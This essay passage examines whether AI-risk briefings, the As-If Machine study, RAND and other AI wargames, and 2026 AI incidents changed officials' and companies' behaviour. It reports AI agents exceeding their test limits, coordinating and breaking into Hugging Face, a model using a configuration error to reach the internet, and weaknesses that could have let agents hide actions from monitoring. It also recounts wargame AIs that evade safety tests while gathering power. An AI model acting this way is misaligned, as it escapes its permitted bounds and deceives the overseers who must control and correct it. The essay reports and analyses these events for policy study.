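That May, Vance told Ross Douthat in an interview that he had read the scenario, and Axios' *First look* (2026) repeats this. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI.

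Some readers of the interview thought it showed that *AI 2027* had failed, because Vance still saw a pause mainly as a way to lose to China. Others were delighted that a vice-president hadn't dismissed the idea at once. I think both have a point. Vance admitted that he didn't know, which left more room for a pause than his Paris speech had. But Douthat had raised the subject, and Vance might have given the same answer if he hadn't read *AI 2027*.

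Vance's position on regulation hardly changed. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down and for governments to coordinate. Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" and said Americans should not be scared (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). In his best-known line, he told AI developers, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop" (NDTV, *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*). But he was arguing that the companies should restrain themselves and give other businesses tools to defend against AI hacking, so that the government wouldn't need to regulate.

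Miotti quotes Vance's Frankenstein line as a sign of growing support for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. That reading depends on leaving out the rest of Vance's remarks, in which he attacked the idea of global rules for AI.

Vance was informed, too. He said he had read everything Amodei had written in the previous couple of weeks and believed Amodei was sincere. He also seemed more willing than Trump to accept that the danger might be real, though he supported much the same policy. Digi24's *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, drawing on the Guardian's report, contrasts him with Trump, who had written that week that AI taking over the world was a hoax. In terms of the four levels, Vance was aware and possibly convinced.

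The administration's rules are consistent with what Vance said in Paris. The Standard describes Executive Order 14409 as rejecting burdensome regulation and ruling out compulsory licences for new models, though it includes some national security measures. By December the White House had told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. The serious AI incidents of that summer are a much more likely cause than an online story Vance had read a year and a half before.

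Vance seems to take superintelligence seriously but to care more about who gets the money. In a speech at Samford University, reported in AiF's *Вэнс*, he said that robots would not take every job but could turn Americans into hired slaves in their own country. He also said that superintelligence could bring either wide prosperity or extreme inequality.

The effects of briefing whole institutions are even harder to judge. Hinton has briefed members of Congress behind closed doors, and the UN Security Council held a session on AI in September 2026, but I can't trace a particular decision to either. Hinton's reputation clearly matters to some politicians. One politician quoted on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book said that while people like Hinton worry about the end of humanity, "I don't think we can afford to ignore that." A private session may let members ask basic questions without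 embarrassment.

### Would more urgency help?

Seifert would not be surprised that Vance read the warnings and carried on. He thinks officials constantly get urgent appeals from many people with detailed forecasts of catastrophe, and the problems look much alike to them. An official's priorities depend on what her two to five closest confidants believe, or perhaps her wider team of 15 to 50. A team that changed course whenever an outsider sounded alarmed would soon fall apart, so good teams learn to resist such appeals. On this view, an official's calm may have little to do with how vividly the danger was described to her.

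Seifert also doubts that a lack of worry is the main obstacle. He writes that many important officials have no clear picture of the threat or of what would reduce it. They need help with the next step, such as something they can get approved next week. Campaigners earn the chance to discuss larger dangers by helping with smaller ones. He accepts that people can urge those close to them to "feel the AGI", but says that a campaigner who tries this with a stranger will usually achieve nothing and may not get a second meeting.

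A politician stopped García Martínez halfway through an explanation and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" He said he could go home very aware and still not know what to do, which is the problem Witte's model predicts. That exchange is part of why she now brings up practical steps earlier in the meeting, though she still includes the extinction warning.

Many officials haven't heard the warnings about superintelligence before, which gives campaigners a good reply to the claim that officials have grown numb to them. García Martínez quotes a campaigner in Washington who, in December 2024, met people in at least five congressional offices who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. One member of Congress didn't know that people can't simply read what is going on inside a large language model. An official in a member's local office asked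 for material explaining what a data centre is.

An older survey suggests that the ignorance was widespread. Sophia Hatz and her colleagues surveyed local American officials in 2022 and, after the release of ChatGPT, in 2023. Many said they didn't know enough to make decisions about AI. Republican support for regulation rose to a majority between the two rounds, and ChatGPT is a more likely reason than any briefing. The results are too old to show how much officials know now, and local officials don't decide national policy.

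Campaigners also accept that a single meeting rarely changes much. In experiments by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, ten-minute doorstep conversations moved people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, which would put the average person ahead of 53% of those who had no conversation. A minister's adviser with twenty other priorities may move even less. So campaigners want officials to hear the same warning several times, from people who don't work together. Repetition should help with the kind of team Seifert describes, because a warning from three independent sources is harder to attribute to one visitor's enthusiasm, but it could also add to the noise he complains about.

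ControlAI's results are evidence against the strongest version of Seifert's objection. Among politicians who agreed to a meeting and hadn't already signed the statement, about half signed, although the person urging them was usually a stranger. But Seifert was writing about diplomats and other decision makers with established teams, whereas a British MP often has two to five staff and can sign a statement without asking a department. ControlAI has hardly tested its method on ministers. It has briefed the prime minister's office, but the government still rejected both the kill switch and the ban.

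Practical help can leave officials with rules they don't understand. An official can adopt an incident-reporting rule drafted by a visitor without knowing what sort of incident the visitor had in mind. When a company later complains that the rule is expensive, nobody in the department will know why it was worth having. The visitor would do better to explain the danger as well, even if the official only wanted the draft.

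## Does simulated experience do more than reading?

JD Vance read *AI 2027* and kept much the same policy afterwards. People who run simulations hope officials will learn more from acting in a simulated crisis than from reading about one. In the best controlled experiments so far, people who wrote about a distant risk as part of their own lives felt closer to it than people who read an expert's story. Their policy views changed a lot on one of the two subjects tested and very little on the other.

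### Writing yourself into the story

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that uses a large language model to help people write about their own lives as if some event had happened. A participant first answers questions about her circumstances, and the program uses her answers to write the opening of a story about her. It also predicts how the event would affect her and works out a plot, which she doesn't see. She then continues the story for six or seven minutes. When she pauses mid-sentence, the program suggests the next few words, which she can accept or ignore.

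Participants accepted about one in six of the program's suggestions. Early testers had disliked being told what they felt, so the researchers instructed the program to leave feelings out. It mostly supplied physical details, such as a street or a kitchen, and participants added their own worries.

The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding. One group wrote about needing a specialist and learning that the wait was 14 months because the government had cut grants that train specialists. A second group read an existing story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment. A third used the program to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. The second experiment, with 894 people, had the same design, but the subject was a cyberattack on satellites, and the second group read an expert story from a NATO workshop.

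Afterwards, everyone answered questions about policy and psychological closeness (how near a risk feels to one's own life). The table shows the effect of co-writing in standard deviations.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against reading the expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against reading the expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
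| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The average co-writer felt closer to the issue than about 64% of the people who had read the expert story. The result was almost the same for two very different subjects, which suggests the method can produce closeness reliably. But one question asked whether participants could clearly imagine how funding cuts would affect them personally. The co-writers had just spent six minutes imagining this, so some of the effect may show only that they had done the task.

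Subtracting one row of the table from another gives a rough estimate of the effect of reading alone. Compared with unrelated writing, reading the expert story made people feel closer to the risk by 0.44 SD for science funding and 0.52 SD for satellites, more than half the effect of co-writing. But it hardly changed their attitudes (−0.06 and 0.13 SD), whereas co-writing about satellites changed both closeness and attitudes.

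Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the personal details, the writing and the AI's suggestions together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the effect. In the first experiment the two stories also differed in tone, because the co-writers imagined something bad happening to themselves while the readers learned about something good happening to a stranger.

### Why satellites and not science funding?

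The researchers think that closeness changes attitudes more when people haven't made up their minds. Compared with satellite cybersecurity, science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and people's views on it were easier to predict from their politics. In the first experiment, co-writing improved attitudes 0.32 SD more than reading did among people who knew little about science funding, and barely more among the rest. The people at Harvard who had heard least about superintelligence also changed their estimates most.

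The researchers changed the questions between the experiments, though, and that could account for part of the difference. The first experiment had only two questions about attitudes. One asked how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade, and imagining a wait for a doctor gives her no reason to change her answer. The second had seven more relevant questions, such as whether she would vote against a candidate who cut spending on satellite security. The researchers considered several other explanations and found little support for them, but they didn't experimentally vary how settled people's opinions were.

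Neither experiment concerned superintelligence. Many people have never thought about superintelligence, just as many have never thought about satellite security, and that similarity is encouraging for campaigners. But about a third of the favourable comments on the satellite story came from people who had noticed how much they relied on satellites, often to pay by card or phone. They had learned something true about their own lives, whereas a story about superintelligence would have to invent both what the AI does and how it becomes able to do it.

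That gives readers more to reject. Even when the story was about satellites, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". About one complaint in six was that the story showed a disrupted life without explaining how the attack had caused it or how better policy could have prevented it. A campaigner who wants support for a treaty would need the story to explain both, and a few minutes set in the reader's own kitchen may not leave much room for that.

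The studies also didn't measure behaviour. The closest they came was asking participants, straight after the task, how they would vote and whether they would oppose cuts. Co-writing about satellites raised these intentions by 0.41 SD compared with reading. If intentions turned into behaviour at the average rate in Webb and Sheeran's review, behaviour would change by about 0.2 SD, and possibly by less once the story had faded from memory.

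Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to make an invented risk feel close. The method worked equally well on people who disliked AI, so distrust of AI is unlikely to protect anyone.

### Two hours advising the president

A tabletop exercise adds other people and a decision to make. RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs a series of two-hour exercises set on the "day after" an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one called Robot Insurgency. Fifty people took part, including 17 current or former government officials. Most of the others were analysts, so the group was better informed than the government as a whole but had less experience of running it.

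Players need no preparation. They play the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator chairs the meeting as the national security adviser. Each player is supposed to represent their department's interests without imitating anyone who has held the job.

In the first turn, an expert tells the players that a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to recommend a response anyway, using options that their imaginary staff have prepared.

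The second turn is set a week later. The attackers turn out to be AI agents that no one controls. They are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what their goals are. The players advise the president again, and the facilitator then asks them to look back at what they recommended before they knew AI agents were responsible. In some sessions they also work backwards from the disaster to discuss what the government could have done to prevent it.

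The hardest decision was how to respond to China. Players thought a Chinese attack would be an act of war and the United States would have to prepare for trouble around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was to blame, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, and in the first turn they had to choose without knowing who was responsible. A reader can understand this dilemma in a minute, but a player may already have recommended confronting a country whose help she needs a week later. She would plausibly remember the lesson longer, though nobody seems to have tested this.

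The players also identified measures a government could take. They wanted a faster way to trace an attack by AI, a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, and backup communications for essential services. Some steps, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack. These proposals are closer to the practical help that Seifert recommends than to a warning, and they may be the exercise's main advantage over a frightening film.

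### How often do players race?

Another RAND exercise, Two Moonshots, was more directly about a race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. Players first learned that China was spending $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. Then an American company claimed to have reached it already and asked the government for help. Players more worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's. Those who stressed the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

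All the players had been through the same crisis, so the experience alone didn't determine which policy they preferred. Their views of the danger may have changed during the two hours, but RAND's summary doesn't include a comparison with their views beforehand.

The oldest of the games is Intelligence Rising, which academics began developing in 2019. Teams play the United States, China and the companies building AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that a session usually has four teams and lasts four to five hours, and that the results support fears of reckless competition. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. It reports that races were destabilising and that players often reached international agreements, which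 then proved hard to keep.

There seems to be no reliable count of how often players raced or cooperated in any of the three organisers' games. A count would also be hard to interpret, because a small change to the starting position can reverse the result. For example, one participant played two versions of the AI Futures Project's exercise, which is based on *AI 2027*. In the first, an American government that was unusually competent and worried about AI led the world into a pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried country, and the AIs won easily.

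The participant attributed this to America's lead in computing power, which left a worried China with little to offer an American government that wasn't afraid. China also had little time, since the game began about nine months before superintelligence. Another participant thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal and might have won. Each version was run only once, so we can't separate the effect of the starting position from the choices of the particular players.

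### Whose lessons do players learn?

A sceptic can object that a game teaches players what its designers already believe. In the AI Futures exercise, each half-hour round covers a few months, and the AI becomes more capable every round at a pace the designers chose. Under these rules, players can't discover that progress will be slow.

The game and the scenario also support each other, because the AI Futures Project drew on wargames when it wrote *AI 2027*. When a reader proposed strategies that the scenario had left out, a team member replied that none had come up in the wargames. He agreed that the strategies were plausible and admitted that the players might just have lacked imagination. But people who play a game based on the scenario are likely to think of the moves the scenario suggests.

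The designers also have a preferred policy. Axios reported that in July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. A player who sees a pause save humanity might conclude that pauses work, when she has learned only that a pause works under these rules. The AIs won in one version, which is evidence that the designers didn't fix the ending, but both versions assumed that superintelligence was months away.

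Superintelligence is the hardest thing to simulate because a person has to play it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who took the part, writes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be. His first job was to roll some dice. In another session, the player drew the AI's goals from a range that included some its makers would want and some they wouldn't. Drawing the goals at least lets different games turn out differently, but the odds of drawing a dangerous AI are the designers' guess.

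Players can notice some of these limits. The participant who played both versions saw the AIs gain control early by persuading the people they advised, and doubted that real AIs would be so persuasive. But in the same session, the American companies' safety tests looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI avoided while it quietly gathered power, and the participant realised that he knew of no good real-life test for that. Anyone can check whether such tests exist without relying on the game's rules.

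Players can also discover consequences that nobody intended to teach. In that game, missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, which unexpectedly made Taiwan's chip factories more important. If the factories add 5% to the world's computing power each month and half of the existing power is destroyed, the same output adds 10% to what remains. Someone can accept this reasoning even if they think the whole scenario is absurd.

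So an exercise can show an official where her department's plans have gaps, and how she and her colleagues behave when they don't know who attacked them. She can't learn from it how likely a rogue AI is, because the designers decide that there will be one. Smith and colleagues say they emphasised loss of control because it could cause very great harm, even though it is unclear how it would happen.

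The players in Proud Prophet had an advantage over RAND's because they were testing the government's real plans for nuclear war. RAND's players complained that the United States had no plan to respond to an attack like the one in their game. An exercise can reveal this kind of gap, but it can't test a plan until someone writes one.

The game Intelligence Rising has several stated aims, which can conflict. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Cambridge research centre that helped develop the game, says it lets decision makers test their own assumptions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), written after the first 30 events, also lists raising awareness and promoting "shared visions for beneficial AI". If a player finds a good reason to think the danger is exaggerated, a facilitator who wants players to test their assumptions should be pleased, but one who wants to raise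 awareness may be tempted to respond by adding another crisis to the game.

Facilitators have a lot of power over how a game goes, since they decide on the spot whether an unexpected move succeeds. One person who had played both the AI Futures game, which took more than six hours, and a 90-minute game wished that both responded more accurately to creative strategies. The player also reported learning about as much from the shorter game. If that is true for others, a busy minister might get most of the benefit in a much shorter session.

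### What a proper trial would compare

RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND has run hundreds of these simulations. RAND researcher Rich Girven calls them a "growing empirical base" on how people reason about AGI policy. They are useful for studying that reasoning, but notes taken during a session can't show what the session changed. None of the three organisers seems to have published a follow-up comparing players with similar people who didn't play.

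Experienced officials will take part in an experiment if invited. In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis simulations with people who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers varied how much players knew about a rival power's use of AI, according to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. They were studying how people would handle a nuclear crisis and did not test whether playing had changed them, but the same approach could test that.

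Researchers could compare simulated experience with reading by randomly assigning officials either to play Robot Insurgency or to read the same scenario and discuss it for two hours without roles. A third group could play an exercise about an ordinary crisis, such as a hurricane, to measure how much of the effect comes from spending an afternoon with friendly experts. If the first group changed no more than the second, the organisers could drop the role-play.

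A fourth group of officials would test the sceptic's objection by playing the same game, except that engineers would regain control of the AI agents within a day. If each group left believing in the ending it was given, the players would mainly be learning the designers' assumptions. If both groups left with similar estimates of the danger but a better idea of which plans were missing, the organisers could fairly claim to be teaching something other than those assumptions.

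Researchers should ask about closeness and beliefs before the exercise, straight afterwards and again three months later, preferably in a survey that doesn't mention the exercise. They should also record what the officials did, including whether any of them asked for another briefing, made a staff member responsible for the subject or started writing the plan that the players had wanted. Officials' diaries and departmental records would be more reliable than their memories.

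Such a trial would be large but feasible. It would need about 120 people in each group, or ten sessions of 12, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.36 SD, the closeness effect in the first As-If Machine experiment. It might need twice as many, because players in the same room influence one another. Detecting a difference of 0.16 SD, the effect on attitudes in that experiment, would take more than 600 people per group. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. They had 119 participants in total, roughly enough for one group of 120.

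## Did the AI incidents of 2026 change what institutions did?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other people's computers, which players in RAND's games had only had to imagine. Within two months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their riskier work, though only for weeks. Governments mostly responded with voluntary commitments and promises to talk, some of which they might have made anyway.

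### Why people hope for a warning shot

Some campaigners have more or less given up on persuading officials in advance and hope for a warning shot instead, because they think a real incident will achieve what argument can't. *Preparing for a warning shot* explains that governments seldom regulate against a danger that hasn't shown itself, so they may not even discuss a pause or compulsory oversight until something has gone wrong. After that, campaigners are only asking them to respond to a failure, which governments do all the time.

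People use the term for very different events. Under one definition that AI Impacts lists, only a global catastrophe counts, and a smaller event that raises concern is a "warning sign". Nothing in 2026 came close to a global catastrophe, so for now only the looser version of the hypothesis, which also counts smaller events, can be tested.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* imagines an AI that runs hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and most people have lost interest by the time investigators find the cause. A commenter on the essay quotes the writer Gwern, who objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". After an incident in which nothing terrible happened, one person concludes that it was a narrow escape and another that the danger was overblown. On this view,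 an incident won't mean much to people unless they already understand the danger. Bengio's reaction to ChatGPT may be an example.

The Option Space, a newsletter, examined when past disasters led to international agreements. It uses the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when three things coincide: people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable solution, and the politics are favourable. An incident supplies only the recognition. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, about 140,000 people left their homes and American regulators tightened their rules. No treaty followed, because the accident had harmed no other country. Chernobyl led to two binding treaties within five months. Its fallout had crossed borders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both sides in the Cold War already belonged to, had the experts to draft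 them.

The 1987 ozone treaty followed even more preparation. Scientists had described the danger in 1974. When others found a hole in the ozone layer in 1985, the United Nations already had a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes for the gases responsible. AI has no equivalent of the atomic energy agency. Going by these cases, even a serious AI incident would probably change rules within a country or an industry long before it produced a treaty.

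A warning shot can also provoke the wrong response. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that an incident reduces the risk of extinction only if it turns people against further AI development. Otherwise, they may focus on defending themselves or building more AI. The paper cites Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, which frightened the United States into a space race and led it to triple the National Science Foundation's annual budget by 1959.

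Institutions did many things in 2026 shortly after an AI incident, but timing alone is poor evidence that the incident caused them. The evidence is stronger if the people responsible gave the incident as their reason, and stronger still if what they did fits the details of what went wrong.

### Mythos and the banks

On 7 April Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of several large banks to the Treasury. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted the banks to know about the risks from Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's latest model, and to protect their systems. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* puts the number of chief executives at five. It says Anthropic had found that the model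 could discover hidden software flaws faster and on a larger scale than any existing tool or human effort. Anthropic therefore kept it from the public and gave a small group of vetted companies access for defence only.

The White House confirmed the reason for the meeting. In Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), the economic adviser Kevin Hassett says that Bessent and Powell went through the cyber risks to make sure the bankers were aware of them. He adds that the bankers were in town for other meetings that day, so the summons was less trouble for everyone than the word "urgent" suggests.

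Mythos hadn't attacked anybody, so this was closer to a demonstration than an incident. It led to action quickly because the danger was specific and the people in the room could act on it the next morning. Reagan's question about *WarGames* had the same advantages.

The warning doesn't seem to have changed the government's wider policy towards banks. A letter to Bessent published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in June says the administration had slashed the number of bank examiners and was curtailing the powers they use against unsafe cyber practices. Its writers object to a whole "deregulation agenda" and would presumably have opposed the cuts without Mythos. But if their account is correct, the same department was telling banks to take the threat seriously while cutting the number of examiners who check whether they do.

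The banks were also preparing for hackers rather than for a loss of control over AI. Advisers to ministers in Europe had drawn the same narrow lesson from Mythos.

Something similar happened on a larger scale in December. The National Security Agency, which protects American government secrets, announced that leading AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Apple and others then urged organisations to switch to newer encryption as soon as possible. The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a private briefing: "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it."

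*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists AI that breaks encryption among possible warning shots, but American agencies differed on whether this incident was one. The NSA described a significant threat, while the White House's cyber office and the agency that defends civilian networks said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, because a significant threat need not be immediate, but a busy official would act on the first and put off acting on the second. Gwern's objection applies even to specialists who have seen the evidence.

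Investors, at least, expected more spending on cybersecurity. Shares in two large cybersecurity companies rose by more than 13% in early trading, while bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell to a two-year low. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* had predicted that alarm about AI hacking would lead to demand for better protection rather than pressure to stop AI development.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

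Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them had joined the attack.

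These AI systems went beyond the limits people had set and worked together to do it. But METR also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. A sceptic can reasonably call this a badly secured exam rather than a bid for power. People who worry about superintelligence would call it instrumental convergence, because the agents broke in while pursuing an ordinary goal. METR's findings are compatible with both readings.

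The break-in was a clearer warning shot than the hypothetical hospital deaths because OpenAI admitted the cause. A cyberattack also disrupted water utilities in Minnesota that month, but *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that nobody had confirmed what part AI played in it.

Most people have never used Hugging Face, so the incident there disrupted few lives, which greatly limited its influence. By contrast, when criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in 2021, drivers queued for petrol and the White House stepped in, although the attack did no physical damage. A 2015 hack that cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours made little lasting impression outside the security world.

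### What the story did in focus groups

Engagious was testing messages about AI risk that summer and ended up with a comparison it hadn't planned. On 28 and 29 July, it tried a script on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies building AI, had warned of it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

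For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". People who might have dismissed talk of catastrophe as fearmongering now had a real example, and many were horrified. They began mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, but they didn't treat the resemblance as a reason for disbelief.

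This is encouraging for the hypothesis, but it isn't an experiment. The groups were small, and Engagious gives no figure for the effect. It also changed the script in other ways. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and the new script acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood. Removing the executives may have helped by itself, since conservatives who distrust technology companies no longer had to take their word for anything. To separate these effects, a researcher could randomly assign people to hear from the executives, hear about the break-in, hear both or hear neither.

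Most of the participants had never heard of the break-in, although it had been public for about a month. They learned of it from someone who had chosen the details and put them in a persuasive order. The incident affected them much as a good story or briefing is meant to, with the large advantage of being true. Campaigners waiting for a warning shot to persuade people by itself would probably have been disappointed in July.

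Engagious's most awkward result for the theory came from the first round, before anyone heard about Hugging Face. Participants supported all six of the policies it proposed, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe:

- the Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks;
- companies would have to report worrying incidents;
- companies would need a way to switch off AI in a crisis;
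- the United States would export fewer AI chips;
- states could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing;
- citizens would have more say over data centres.

A campaigner who wants compulsory testing may therefore not need to frighten anyone first. Conservatives even preferred hearing about specific measures to hearing about "more regulation". The result is weaker evidence about harder cases, because none of the six policies would stop anyone from building superintelligence, and people in a focus group give up nothing by approving of a policy. Fear might still decide whether voters care enough to punish a politician who ignores the subject. In polls that summer, few voters cared that much.

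### What the companies did

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Axios reported this alongside OpenAI's plan to rewrite its safety rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI was also about to release GPT-6 Astra, and had said it couldn't rule out a critical level of hacking ability in the model. It might have slowed down for that reason even without the break-in.

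The second pause is the clearest case in 2026 of an incident changing what an institution did. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October, so the pause began on about 20 September, the day of the incident. OpenAI named the incident as its reason, and its repairs were consistent with that. It set teams of agents to try to escape, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access when training resumed.

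OpenAI's pause doesn't show that anyone there had come to feel the danger of superintelligence. A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that accidents are useful mainly to engineers, who can study failures in detail, as air-crash investigators do, and that generating political will is beside the point. The pause looks a lot like that kind of engineering response. It was also prudent for a company in legal danger. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might have sued.

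Engineers' repairs can be useful whatever the motive, but outsiders can't easily check them. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, said in October that an earlier pilot review had found more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected the safeguards in use, but the reviewers said they hadn't verified this.

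At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The stated reason was that the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, not that any incident had occurred. OpenAI may have taken the test result more seriously because agents exceeding their permissions had embarrassed it worldwide in July. Postponing the release would also have done it less harm than usual, because it had begun selling the previous version only a few weeks earlier.

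In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short, but on 31 August it announced that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Those break-ins explain the pause more directly than the Hugging Face incident does, although the news from Hugging Face could have made Anthropic check its own records more closely. Both companies may have learned mainly from their own accidents.

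On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which went further than any of these pauses. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and for governments to cooperate. Altman and Musk joined the call. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which is the only one a company can take alone, and Altman promised to match that commitment.

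The essay came two months after the break-in, and several other things could have prompted Amodei to write it. He wrote that AI was starting to speed up its own development across the industry, which would be a reason for alarm even if no agent had ever hacked anyone. Staff made a similar appeal in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Four days before the essay appeared, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Coxon wrote that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Amodei had reason to respond to such concerns if he wanted to keep his researchers. He had also been writing about AI's dangers for years, so the summer's events probably affected his timing more than his opinion.

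### What governments did

On 29 September six companies signed an agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord's name is misleading because American officials now use "super intelligence" for all AI, including systems that answer customers' emails. They use the term because Trump dislikes the word "AI" and prefers "super intelligence".

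The incidents seem to have influenced what the accord covers. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a December meeting with officials about carrying it out, the companies agreed to set up controls so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Unexpected access of this kind is a fair description of what happened to Hugging Face.

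It is less clear that the incidents are why an accord exists at all. Amodei had raised the idea of a slowdown two weeks before, and he and Altman had just briefed the UN Security Council. Both the companies and the administration had good reason to prefer promises to laws. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. If the administration held this view before July, it could have chosen a voluntary accord after any sort of public pressure.

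In the same week, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI and to open a channel for discussing AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline of 1963. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two countries were to meet for the dialogue by November. The Chinese statement called it an AI dialogue, not a "super intelligence" dialogue, so the two governments hadn't agreed on its name or on the danger of superintelligence.

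The word "incidents" fits the summer's events, but neither government's announcement, as quoted in the press, named a specific incident. The United States and China had already held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes this autumn's discussions as part of trade negotiations in the days before Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington. Governments preparing for a summit look for something the leaders can announce, and an agreement to keep talking is among the easiest things to arrange. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that American officials announced plans for the incident line before the leaders met, and that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

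Trump refused to slow AI down. The day after Amodei's essay, he warned against a slowdown and complained of "negative forces" predicting things that he said wouldn't happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). He then said that all the country needed was a smart president (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). In a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, he called the idea of AI taking over "a hoax". Later in September, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

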